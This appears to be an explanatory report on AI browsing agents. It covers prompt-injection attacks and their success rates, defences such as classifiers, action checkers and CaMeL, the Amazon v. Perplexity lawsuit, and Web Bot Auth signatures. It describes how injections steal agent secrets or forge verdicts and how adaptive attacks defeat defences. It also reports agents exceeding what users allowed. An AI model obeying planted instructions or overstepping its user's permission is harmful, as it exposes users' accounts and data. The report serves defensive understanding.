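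This setting is as safe as it sounds only if the agent has no access to anything else. A local agent that reads the news in its user's everyday browser may also be able to open the user's email and bank account, so for security purposes it belongs in the second column.

A shopping agent needs an account and often a way to pay, so the user has to give it something worth stealing. The user can review the basket before paying, and a card limit caps the damage from a single bad purchase. Neither measure protects the address and order history that the agent can read. The most likely loss, and the hardest to notice, is that the agent buys a slightly worse or more expensive product because its page was better written.

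The most dangerous setting is unattended work with company credentials, because the agent often has private data, reads messages from strangers and can send data out. In the GitHub attacks, the most common goal was to steal the agent's secrets (44%). The others were to make the agent do a task outside its job (37%) or to forge its verdict (19%), for example by making it approve a report it should have stopped.

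Companies can add to the danger by letting agents give each other instructions in places where outsiders can write. Nakibly and Babo found 178 projects whose agents or other software coordinate through hidden comments in public discussions. In ten of the projects, 47 of these comments recorded an approval, a readiness to merge new code or a skipped check. Anyone allowed to comment can type the same words. They saw no attacker copy a project's real hidden comments, and they didn't test whether the software checks who wrote them. If it doesn't, an outsider could approve a change by posting a comment.

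## Which defences protect an agent, and how well do they hold?

An operator can train an agent's model to ignore instructions planted in web pages, scan pages before the model reads them, and check each action before the agent carries it out. The operator can also keep untrusted text from influencing the agent's decisions, limit what the agent can access, and ask the user before risky steps. Developers usually combine several of these defences, because an attacker who keeps trying can get past most of them.

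Training, scanning and checking all depend on a model detecting the attack. Separation, limits and confirmation can contain the damage even when the model misses an attack, but they make the agent less useful or give the user more to do.

### Training the model to ignore planted orders

Developers train the model on pages that contain planted instructions and reward it for continuing with the user's task. They can also mark untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's request. Microsoft calls this spotlighting, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists it among Microsoft's defences.

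In December 2025, OpenAI described how it was hardening its Atlas browser. It had trained a model to attack the browser's agent, then trained the agent on the attacks that succeeded. One planted email made the agent send a resignation letter when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI also conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

In Anthropic's August 2025 tests of its Chrome extension, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November, the rate with improved safeguards was about 1%, in a different and harder test. The November test used an adaptive attacker that combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment.

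VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that the AI developer Anthropic was publishing such rates by number of attempts and by safeguards. The table combines VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 with later figures from The Decoder. In the desktop test, the model operated a computer through its screen. The test from Gray Swan, a security company, covers prompt injection in general.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
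|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Desktop, without safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Desktop, without safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Desktop, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.8% |
| Mythos 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.6% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

Opus 4.6 was probably easy to hijack in some scenarios and very hard in others. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded more than 99% of the time within 25 attempts, but the actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. The two rates at 200 attempts match 11 and 8 out of 14, which suggests that the test had few scenarios.

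Anthropic reported that no attacks succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent across 129 scenarios. That is a big improvement, though a model that attackers could hijack in 2.3% of such scenarios would still have a one-in-twenty chance of the same result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Opus 5.5 reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, so the attack success rate against it in browsers is probably close to zero too. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as a coding and desktop agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production.

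The *BrowseSafe++* results are much less encouraging. Revised attacks succeeded on 31% of tasks even against Anthropic's Sonnet 5. But that is a different model, and the benchmark also counts attacks that only corrupt the agent's answer. A buyer comparing two agents needs to know what each test counted as a successful attack and how many attempts it allowed.

Opus 5.5 is also more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their messages, as Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) describes. Models learn to give the user's message more weight than a web page, but they can't easily tell which parts of that message the user wrote. This may make the poisoned "Summarize with AI" buttons more effective, because their text also arrives as part of the user's message. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* now covers pasted text in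 its advice to developers.

Anthropic's safeguards hand some requests for its Fable models to a fallback model, so the model that reads a page may not be the one the operator chose. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that the fallback was handling the request in every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1. An operator who relies on the main model's figures should therefore test the fallback too.

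Cheaper models are catching up at ignoring hidden commands. Anthropic's budget model, Haiku 5.5, is much better at this than its predecessor (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*). Operators often use small models for bulk browsing, so this improvement may protect more agents than a similar gain in the most expensive model.

### What happens when the attacker adapts

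A defence can look excellent because nobody has tried to beat it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get around a model's safety rules). For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The researchers used a program that proposed some text, observed how the defended model responded, and used the result to write a better version, repeating this thousands of times if necessary. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Spotlighting, which had held some older attacks to a success rate of about 1%, failed more than 95% of the time. The researchers also ran a contest with over 500 people, who found a successful attack for every scenario.

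These tests favoured the attacker. Some attacks used the model's internal calculations, which someone posting a product review can't see, and thousands of tries are practical only on a private copy of the agent. Still, the tests show that a low success rate for fixed attacks is a poor guide to how well a defence will hold once attackers know about it.

Later attacks have also beaten defences that the attackers hadn't studied. In WebTrap, which spreads its instructions over several pages, the attacker didn't know which defences the agent used. Liu and colleagues worded the planted text like a system instruction or a change to the site's workflow, so that it would still work on an agent told to ignore injected text. Every defence that clearly weakened WebTrap also made the agent fail more of its users' tasks.

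Choi and colleagues found that defences that look only for instructions also miss forged data. Escaping, the standard way to stop text from passing as code, doesn't solve this. It adds a marker to each quotation mark or bracket in the untrusted text so that a conventional program treats these characters as ordinary text, but a language model may still read a marked bracket as the end of the untrusted text.

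Changing how the agent reads a page doesn't help much either, at least when the planted text is visible. Korgul and colleagues tried screenshots, page code and accessibility trees (the simplified page structure that screen readers use), alone and together, and the attack success rates barely changed.

### Scanning pages and actions

A classifier can scan each page before the agent's model reads it. If the page appears to contain an attack, the agent's software can remove the suspicious part, warn the model or stop. Other classifiers check what the agent is about to do, for example by looking for a password in a form it is about to submit. An operator can add or update a classifier without retraining the agent's model. Microsoft sells a classifier called Prompt Shields.

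Scanning has the same problem as bot detection. Hostile pages are so rare that most alarms would be false. The crawl by Khodayari and colleagues found 8 planted instructions per million pages. At that rate, a classifier that catches 95% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would raise about eight correct alarms and 1,000 false ones per million pages. A user whose agent opens 50 pages a day would get a false alarm about every 20 days, which is tolerable if the agent skips the page. A company running 1,000 such agents would get 50 a day, and its staff would soon stop investigating them.

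Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the combined rate only if the layers fail independently. If the model obeys 2% of attacks and a classifier misses 10%, for example, 0.2% should get through. The real rate may be higher, because an attacker who adapts will look for text that gets past both. In the desktop tests of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's safeguards lowered the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, a reduction of only about a quarter.

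### Checking each action against the user's goal

A second model can compare each action the agent is about to take with the user's request. If the user asked for a comparison of hotels and the agent tries to open the user's email, the second model can block the action without having to recognise the planted text that caused it.

The checker is safest if it never reads the page, since the page could hijack it too. Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) describes a checker for a coding agent that sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the material the agent has read or the agent's explanations. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user allowed. Those cases were mostly overeagerness, not hijacking, but they show how hard it is to infer permission from a short request.

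Vague requests are the main problem. "Sort out my trip" could justify opening the user's email, paying a deposit or cancelling a booking. An attacker can choose a harmful action that fits the request, as WebTrap does when it presents the attacker's task as a required step.

A checker also needs to know what an action will do. "Click item 17" looks harmless if the checker doesn't know that item 17 is the "Buy Now" button. The agent's software should look up the real button and its address and give those to the checker. If the checker relies on the agent's record of events, an attacker can mislead the checker as well as the agent. In one attack by Choi and colleagues, a fake tool response in a proposed code change tricked a coding agent into approving the change without reviewing the code.

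Each check also takes time. A one-second check on every action would add half a minute to a task with 30 actions. An operator can save most of that time by checking only actions that send, buy, delete or share something.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a defence that assumes a model will sometimes obey planted text. CaMeL uses two models and a conventional program called the interpreter. The planner model reads the user's request but no outside content. The reader model reads outside content but can't use tools.

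Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the name of the file.

1. The planner writes a short program: open the notes, extract the address and file name, fetch the file, and email it to that address.
2. The interpreter runs the program and opens the notes. The planner never sees them.
3. The reader goes through the notes and returns two values, an address and a file name.
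4. The interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may see it.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter applies a security rule. Everyone receiving the file must already have permission to read it. If Bob has permission, the email goes out. Otherwise the interpreter stops and asks the user.

Suppose an attacker has added a line to the notes telling the AI to forward the user's whole inbox. The reader may try to follow the instruction, but it can return only an address and a file name. The planner's program has no step that forwards an inbox, so the inbox isn't forwarded.

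A cleverer attacker would replace Bob's address with their own. The reader would return the false address, and the program would try to send the file there. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, because the planned steps are still the ones the user wanted. The rule in step 5 blocks the email, because the attacker has no permission to read the file. But if the attacker instead changes the file name to that of another document Bob may read, the program emails Bob the wrong file.

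CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a set of tests in simulated email, banking and similar services, with its security guarantees in place. An undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and developers pay for). Its guarantees cover only what the security rules forbid, so someone has to write good rules for every tool.

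The labels also have to come from a reliable source. If the interpreter takes a comment's author from the website's record, text inside the comment can't change the label. But if a model works out the author by reading the whole page, forged data could make it pick the wrong author, and the interpreter would then enforce the wrong label. Microsoft's FIDES uses a similar system of labels and rules, so its labels need a reliable source too.

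CaMeL is harder to apply to browsing than to email because its planner has to decide on the steps before anyone has seen the page, while a web agent normally chooses each click by looking at the result of the last one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out possible branches in advance, such as what to do if a pop-up appears. On a set of desktop tasks, this kept up to 57% of the performance of leading agents. Planted instructions couldn't add new steps, but an attacker could still alter the screen to steer the agent into the wrong branch, for instance with a false notice that a room had sold out.

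For now, this approach suits routine jobs with known steps better than open-ended browsing. A company that processes the same kind of invoice every day can write the plan and the rules once, but someone planning a holiday probably can't.

### Limiting sites and credentials

An operator can limit the damage from any hijack, even an unnoticed one, by restricting what the agent can access and spend. If the agent works in a separate browser profile with no email login, the hotel page that sends it to its user's webmail can't get at any email. A virtual payment card with a $100 limit caps what a fake shop can take. OpenAI advises Atlas users to keep the agent logged out unless a task needs an account, and Anthropic launched its Chrome extension with financial sites blocked.

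A list of permitted sites is weaker protection than it looks, because an attacker can post a review or comment on a site the operator trusts, as in the Reddit attack on Comet. The agent can also leak data through a permitted site, since the attacker can read anything the agent posts there publicly. The list helps most when the permitted sites don't carry content from strangers.

A company can split risky work between two agents. Suppose it wants to sort bug reports from the public. One agent reads the reports and has no passwords or access tokens. For each report, it can return only one of these labels: "bug", "duplicate", "question" or "unclear". A second agent has access to the project, but it never sees the reports and acts only on the labels. An attacker could still get a report mislabelled, but couldn't use it to steal the project's access token.

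These limits make the agent somewhat less useful. An agent without email access can't fetch an emailed login code, and one that can't open unfamiliar sites may miss the cheapest hotel. Someone also has to update the permissions as the work changes, and people in a hurry tend to grant too many.

### Asking the user before risky steps

An agent can pause before it buys something, sends a message or deletes a file. This gives the user a chance to stop it if it has been hijacked or has misunderstood the request.

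People quickly get used to approving an agent's requests. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless, but someone who has approved 50 harmless requests probably won't study the next one closely. VentureBeat reports that Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, objects to expecting ordinary users to spot suspicious actions themselves.

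Fewer and better permission requests would help. When Anthropic confined Claude Code to chosen folders and network addresses, permission requests fell by 84% in the company's internal use, because the agent no longer had to ask before acting within those limits. An operator could similarly let a browser agent read and compare freely on a few sites, and have it ask the user only before sending data or spending money.

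The request must also describe the action accurately. In tests by Choi and colleagues, Anthropic's Chrome extension made a vague request to click. A good request gives the shop's address, the items and the full price. The agent's software should take these from the checkout page, because a hijacked model could describe the purchase falsely.

An agent working overnight has nobody to approve risky steps. It can save them for the morning, but then the user faces a long list of requests at once and is more likely to approve them all. Tasks that can't wait need strict limits instead.

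An agent that resists an attack may still fail to finish its work. In the tests by Korgul and colleagues, agents hit the 35-step limit after encountering planted text in 639 of 3,780 runs, which suggests that they were repeating actions without making progress. An operator should limit the agent's time and spending, and have it report when it gets stuck.

### Biased content, false facts and refusals

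These defences do little to prevent the losses that agents encounter most often. A flattering product description contains no instruction for the model to ignore or a classifier to detect. CaMeL passes the description on as data, and a site on the permitted list can still slant its own pages. A user who confirms the purchase may notice a high price, but won't notice that the agent left out a better product.

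An operator can reduce a shop page's influence on an agent's choice by separating facts from presentation. The agent copies each product's price, size and delivery date into a table, leaving out badges and advertising copy. It then chooses from the table several times, with the products in a new random order each time. If two products are equally good and the agent prefers whichever comes first, each should win about half the time. Sellers no longer gain from a product's position on the page, but the agent is no better at judging quality.

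Using two models from different companies can also help, because text tuned to influence one model's choice may fail with the other, as Kong and colleagues found. If the models disagree, the operator can show the user both choices.

Conventional software can protect against some manipulative designs with a simple check. Before the agent pays, the software compares the basket with the user's order and stops the purchase if the basket contains an extra item or the total exceeds a limit. This should catch pre-ticked insurance more reliably than a warning in the agent's instructions, which did little to protect GPT-4o in tests by Cuvin and colleagues.

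The best protection against false facts is to check a second source, which was enough to expose the fake DeBank site in Zscaler's tests. The second source has to be independent, since one seller can run several review sites and many pages copy each other. An agent can also verify a price by checking the total at checkout, and test code in an isolated environment before using it.

If a site refuses the agent, the operator can look for an official interface, which gives the agent permitted access and returns information in fixed fields, without pop-ups or pre-ticked boxes. The results can still include sellers' descriptions, which may contain planted instructions, and the site still decides which products come first. Many sites have no such interface. In that case, the agent should tell the user which site refused it and let the user open the page. Otherwise, the user may think the comparison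 covered every shop.

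## May a site lawfully refuse an agent sent by its own customer?

In the United States, a website can generally block an agent even if the site's own customer sent it. Amazon has blocked dozens of agents, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. The law is less clear about an agent that gets in anyway. To sue, the site has to work out whether the agent's operator or the user is responsible.

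The main case so far is Amazon's suit against Perplexity over the Comet browser. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, found that Amazon was unlikely to win under federal anti-hacking law because Amazon's customers, not Perplexity, were accessing the site. The court did not order Amazon to allow Comet on its site, and Amazon can still enforce its terms of service.

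### How the dispute reached court

Comet has an optional AI assistant that can find and buy products on Amazon while the customer is signed in. According to the appeal brief described in PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back*, the assistant can't log in by itself and needs the user's approval to buy.

According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. Perplexity declined to give Comet's assistant its own user-agent string, the text a browser sends to identify itself. A separate string would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant.

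On August 19, 2025, Amazon set up a technical barrier to keep Perplexity's Comet out of customers' accounts. Amazon alleges that Perplexity released a new version of Comet within 24 hours to get around it (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). On October 31, Amazon (2025) sent Perplexity a letter accusing it of deliberately avoiding identification and putting customers' data at risk.

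Amazon sued Perplexity four days later, arguing in its complaint that trespassing with "code rather than a lockpick" was no less unlawful (Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

### Anti-hacking law and the Power Ventures case

Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 federal law that allows both criminal prosecution and private lawsuits. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a company in Amazon's position must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization, or beyond the authorization it had, and obtained information. In practice, almost any computer on the internet counts as protected. The company must also show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

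The two sides disputed both access and authorization. On authorization, a precedent favored Amazon, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a service that let people manage several social networks in one place, and its users gave it their Facebook logins. Facebook sent a letter demanding that it stop, but Power Ventures carried on. The Ninth Circuit held that this continued access was unauthorized, even though the users had agreed to it.

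On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney applied the same principle to Comet. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted by Courthouse News. She granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can issue before trial if the plaintiff seems likely to win. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required the company to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected.

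Chesney gave little weight to Perplexity's argument that it would lose its head start in AI shopping, because Comet could still shop on other websites. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it on March 17 while considering the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

### Why the appeals court ruled for Perplexity

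The panel of three judges looked first at access, and so never had to decide whether Amazon's permission was necessary. Its ruling depends on how Comet's assistant works:

1. The user asks the assistant to find a product on Amazon.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for using the page.
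4. The user's browser carries them out and exchanges data with Amazon's servers.

Amazon's expert conceded that Perplexity's computers sent no requests directly to Amazon. On August 4, 2026, the panel held that "access" means entering a computer system, and that it was the customers who did so. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes "whoever" gains unauthorized access, meaning a person or company, and the panel considered the assistant a tool, however advanced.

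Even if the assistant is a tool, the law could apply to Perplexity if the company used that tool to enter Amazon's systems. Judge Eric Tung raised this possibility at the hearing, Stockopedia reports, suggesting that on one view the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then goes in. The panel rejected that view because only the user's computer communicated with Amazon. Power Ventures, by contrast, had used its own systems to send messages on Facebook.

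The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. Under Amazon's reading of the law, people could face criminal charges for using an AI browser. The panel reached the same result under California's computer-access law, which defines access more broadly but still applies to the person who gains access or causes it.

To keep the injunction, Amazon also had to show that it would suffer serious harm without it. It argued that the assistant might not choose the best product or price for a customer. The panel found this argument weak and Amazon's security concerns unconvincing. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

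The distinction between the user's computer and Perplexity's is easy to apply but awkward for agents, because the user sets the goal while Perplexity's servers determine the clicks. If those servers also ran the browser, Perplexity might have broken the law, even though the customer could make the same request and receive the same product. The panel acknowledged that existing cases were not a perfect match for AI agents.

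### Cloud agents and more independent agents

The ruling gives much less protection to a cloud agent such as ChatGPT Agent, because the AI company's own servers contact the site. Cooley warns that such direct contact, or greater control by the company, could lead a court to find that the company itself accessed the site.

Operators of local agents, which sites find hardest to detect, also have the better defence under anti-hacking law. An operator choosing between the two designs now has a legal reason to run the browser on the user's computer, where a hijacked agent may be able to reach the user's email and other accounts.

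It is unclear how independent an agent has to be before its operator becomes responsible. Someone who asks Comet to find a particular phone charger clearly started the visit. If an agent decides overnight that its user is low on coffee, chooses a shop and places an order, it is harder to say that the user accessed the site. A court could still point to the user's standing instruction.

The ruling is also preliminary. The court assessed Amazon's chances of winning on the evidence so far, and federal courts outside the Ninth Circuit don't have to follow its decision.

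### Amazon turns to its terms of service

In August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider its ruling, but the court left it in place on September 10. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court. According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon accuses Perplexity in the complaint of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers were doing. If Amazon could prove that those servers had contacted its own, it would remove the main factual basis for the August ruling.

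Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before. In a pop-up, it told people who sent Muse to its store that an unauthorized agent violated the Conditions of Use, "to which our customers have agreed". Amazon had asked Meta to remove the store from Muse, and Meta had declined. Amazon also complained that Muse didn't identify itself and appeared to save customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use a password without seeing it.

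Robots.txt did not help Amazon block Meta's Muse because the agent had no name of its own for the file to list, according to *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026). *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

Both the pop-up and the amended complaint rely on contract law. The panel had confirmed in a footnote to its August ruling that Amazon could still use its terms of service to control how its users access the site. But according to Perplexity's brief, Amazon has acknowledged that Perplexity is not a party to those terms. Amazon might argue instead that Perplexity induced customers to break them, which is a separate wrong under California law.

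A website can win on a contract claim even if its anti-hacking claim under the CFAA fails. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit ruled for the data company hiQ Labs, holding that collecting public LinkedIn profiles did not count as access without authorization. Later that year, the lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ, as Ropes & Gray notes.

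The table compares the main claims a site might bring in the United States.

| Claim | What the site has to show | Use against an agent in a customer's account |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-hacking law | The defendant accessed the site without authorization | Weak against the operator of a local agent such as Comet, stronger if the operator's servers contact the site |
| Breach of contract | The defendant broke terms it had accepted | Simplest against the account holder |
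| Trespass to chattels | The defendant interfered with the site's servers | Difficult if the agent opens only a few pages |
| Anti-circumvention law | The defendant bypassed a technical barrier protecting copyrighted work | Possible if the agent gets past a CAPTCHA or similar check |
| Copyright | The defendant copied protected content | Usually more relevant to crawlers |

Trespass to chattels means interfering with someone's belongings, here a server. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), California's highest court held that this claim requires damage to the computer system or an effect on how it worked. A site could show that more easily against a crawler making millions of requests than against an agent buying a charger.

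### Could the user be liable?

If the customer is the one accessing the site, the customer may also be the one breaking its rules. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, raises this possibility in comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, asking whether Amazon could now bring anti-hacking or other claims against Perplexity's users.

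An anti-hacking claim against an ordinary customer looks weak. Customers have permission to use their own accounts, and the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that a person does not violate the CFAA by misusing information they are allowed to see. One person's shopping is also unlikely to cause $5,000 in losses. The risk would be greater for someone who sent an agent through another account after Amazon had closed theirs.

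A contract claim would be simpler, because customers accept Amazon's terms when they open an account. But suing a customer over one agent's visit would cost far more than Amazon could hope to recover. Amazon is more likely to close the account, which may still hold a gift card balance.

A business has more reason to worry about being sued. If it runs agents on its own servers and signs in with its own accounts, it is both the operator and the user. It can't argue that someone else accessed the site, and it has probably accepted the site's terms. If the site sends a letter telling it to stop, *Power Ventures* suggests that continuing could violate the CFAA as well.

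An agent that clicks "I agree" may also bind its user to new terms the user has never read. Nearly every US state has adopted an electronic-transactions law under which software can form a contract for someone even if nobody reviewed what it did.

Operators may also be liable. Goldman compares Comet's situation to a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster sued RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy scarce tickets. By his reading, the brokers ran the software themselves, while RMG passed their requests through many IP addresses to make blocking harder. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much an operator does to help its users, and he worries that this will produce inconsistent rulings and high legal costs.

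### Bypassed barriers and copied content

The RMG case also involved the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which sites now use against scrapers. The Act prohibits bypassing a technical measure that controls access to copyrighted work. The court found that Ticketmaster would probably win on this claim because RMG's software got past the CAPTCHA protecting Ticketmaster's ticket pages.

Reddit made a similar argument in October 2025, when it sued Perplexity and three data-collection companies. It alleged that the companies had copied Reddit posts from Google's search results by bypassing Google's protections against bots. Google sued one of them, SerpApi, that December.

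Those two suits concern large-scale copying. The same law would be harder to use against an agent whose user is signed in, since the site has already given that person access to the page. The site could argue that its permission covered only the person. A request in robots.txt alone would be a weak basis for such a claim, because the file doesn't stop anyone from opening a page.

A copyright claim depends on what the defendant copied and whether it had a legal reason to, while a computer-access claim depends on who entered a system and with whose permission. A training crawler can therefore infringe copyright by copying a page open to everyone, and an agent can enter an account unlawfully even if it only reads an order history that isn't protected by copyright.

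The two can overlap, because an agent also makes copies. Comet sends pictures of Amazon's pages to Perplexity's servers, which raises the question of whether Perplexity or the user made those copies. Goldman points to a case in which the cable company Cablevision ran a remote video recorder for its customers. The court held that the customers made the recordings, because they pressed the button.

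### Should customers be able to choose their tools?

Amazon's customers can use a password manager to sign in or a screen reader to hear a page. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant belongs in the same category, since "the only relevant access to Amazon’s servers" was by users of Comet, its browser (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). If a site's owner can forbid any tool, the owner can forbid tools that save customers money.

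Amazon has a financial reason to refuse its customers' agents. It earned about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS, and Perplexity told the court that agents "don't have eyeballs" to see ads. Agents respond to badges and the order of products, as earlier sections showed, but advertisers may not pay as much to reach them.

Others supported Perplexity for broader reasons. The digital rights group EFF argues in its *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) that the CFAA should cover only real hacking, and that broad readings have harmed security research and competition. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the AI research group EleutherAI joined the brief. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the ACLU warned in another brief that Amazon's reading would discourage journalists and researchers from using automated tools to study online platforms,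 according to the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI*.

Amazon's best argument is that an agent in a customer's account can harm people other than that customer. In its request for a rehearing, quoted in MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026), Amazon called agents "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive" and argued that site owners are best placed to guard against them. Research on prompt injection gives this argument some support, since a planted review can trick an agent into clicking "Buy Now" and the shop then has to deal with the refund.

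Amazon also compares agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits a company that builds a business on someone else's shop better than it fits a person who already has an account and wants help using it.

Amazon has a stronger case for making agents identify themselves than for refusing all of them. A shop that can recognise an agent can watch for hijacked sessions, require confirmation before an expensive purchase, and distinguish the agent from a thief with a stolen password. The customer loses little when an agent identifies itself. But the agent is then easy to block, and Amazon's treatment of Muse gives operators little confidence that disclosure will get their agents in. Perplexity's secrecy made Amazon's security work harder, but it also kept Comet usable on Amazon.

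Goldman sees no easy answer. If sites could set legally binding barriers for every tool, people might have to check the rules before visiting any page. But sites would have trouble fending off hostile bots if they couldn't set any such barriers.

### European Union

The European Union also treats copying and access separately. Its 2019 copyright directive allows companies to copy lawfully accessible content for data mining, a rule that matters mainly for crawlers. Owners can opt out by reserving that right, which for online content requires a machine-readable notice.

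A 2013 EU directive requires member states to criminalize intentionally entering a computer system without right by breaking through a security measure, at least in serious cases. An agent that signs in with its user's valid login doesn't obviously do that, but one that defeats a block might.

Contract terms can matter in Europe too. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a price comparison site took flight data from the airline's website. The EU's highest court held that if neither copyright nor the EU's special database right protects a database, the site owner may restrict its use by contract.

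In banking, however, the EU's 2015 payment services directive gives customers the right to authorize a licensed company to read their online payment accounts or start payments from them. The bank can refuse only for good reasons, such as suspected fraud, and the company has to identify itself to the bank each time it connects. The directive doesn't cover shops, but it lets customers choose their tools, as Perplexity's supporters want, and ensures that the bank knows who is signing in, as Amazon wants for its own site.

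## How can an agent prove which company runs it?

Even if Perplexity had given Comet's assistant its own user-agent string, as Amazon wanted, any other program could have copied it.

A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake. The leading proposal is Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard. The agent signs its requests, and the site checks which web address the signature belongs to. If the site knows that OpenAI owns chatgpt.com, it can tell a real ChatGPT request from an imitation. The signature doesn't show that the agent is well behaved or that its user approved what it is doing.

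### Why names and IP addresses fall short

Changing the user-agent string in an ordinary copy of Chrome takes less than a minute, according to slides that Google presented in July 2025. The string also affects how pages display, so an agent that uses Chrome's engine may need to identify itself as Chrome even if its operator would rather use the agent's own name.

Operators can also publish the IP addresses their bots use. This works if nobody else uses those addresses, but most operators rent servers from cloud companies, which pass addresses from one customer to another. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the Web Bot Auth draft, points out that buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge. The block may also come with a bad reputation from its previous owner.

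Sites struggle to verify who runs each bot. According to minutes of a July 2025 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2025), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, the BBC reported that bots made 23% of requests to its main site. Few of these bots published details of their networks, and many ran on the same cloud services. The hosting company Vercel was verifying more than 100 bots and had to maintain a library of different methods to do so.

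An agent could instead agree on a password with each site, but that is impractical for an agent that might visit any site on the web.

### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth uses a pair of keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. Anyone with the matching public key can check those signatures but can't make new ones. A request goes like this:

1. The operator publishes its public key in a small file, the key directory, at a fixed place on its own domain.
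2. Before sending a request, the agent writes out a short text containing the domain it is visiting, the address of the key directory, and the times when the signature starts and expires. It signs this text with the private key and adds the signature to the request's headers.
3. The site reads the directory's address from the headers and fetches the public key. It keeps a copy, so it doesn't need to fetch the key again for every request.
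4. The site puts together the same text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If anyone has changed a signed part on the way, or the signature has expired, the check fails.
5. The site applies its own rule for that address, such as letting the agent in, limiting its requests or blocking it.

The table explains the headers in the draft's example but leaves out the "https" prefix of the address. The label `sig` shows which headers belong together.

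| Header or field | Example value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | `sig="signer.example.com"` | Where the operator publishes its keys |
| `Signature-Input` | `sig=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig")` | The signature covers the site's domain and the address above |
| `created` | `1700000000` | When the agent signed, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| `expires` | `1700011111` | When the signature expires, about three hours later |
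| `keyid` | `"ba3e64=="` | Which of the operator's keys to use |
| `tag` | `"web-bot-auth"` | What the signature is for |
| `Signature` | `sig=abc==` | The signature itself, shortened |

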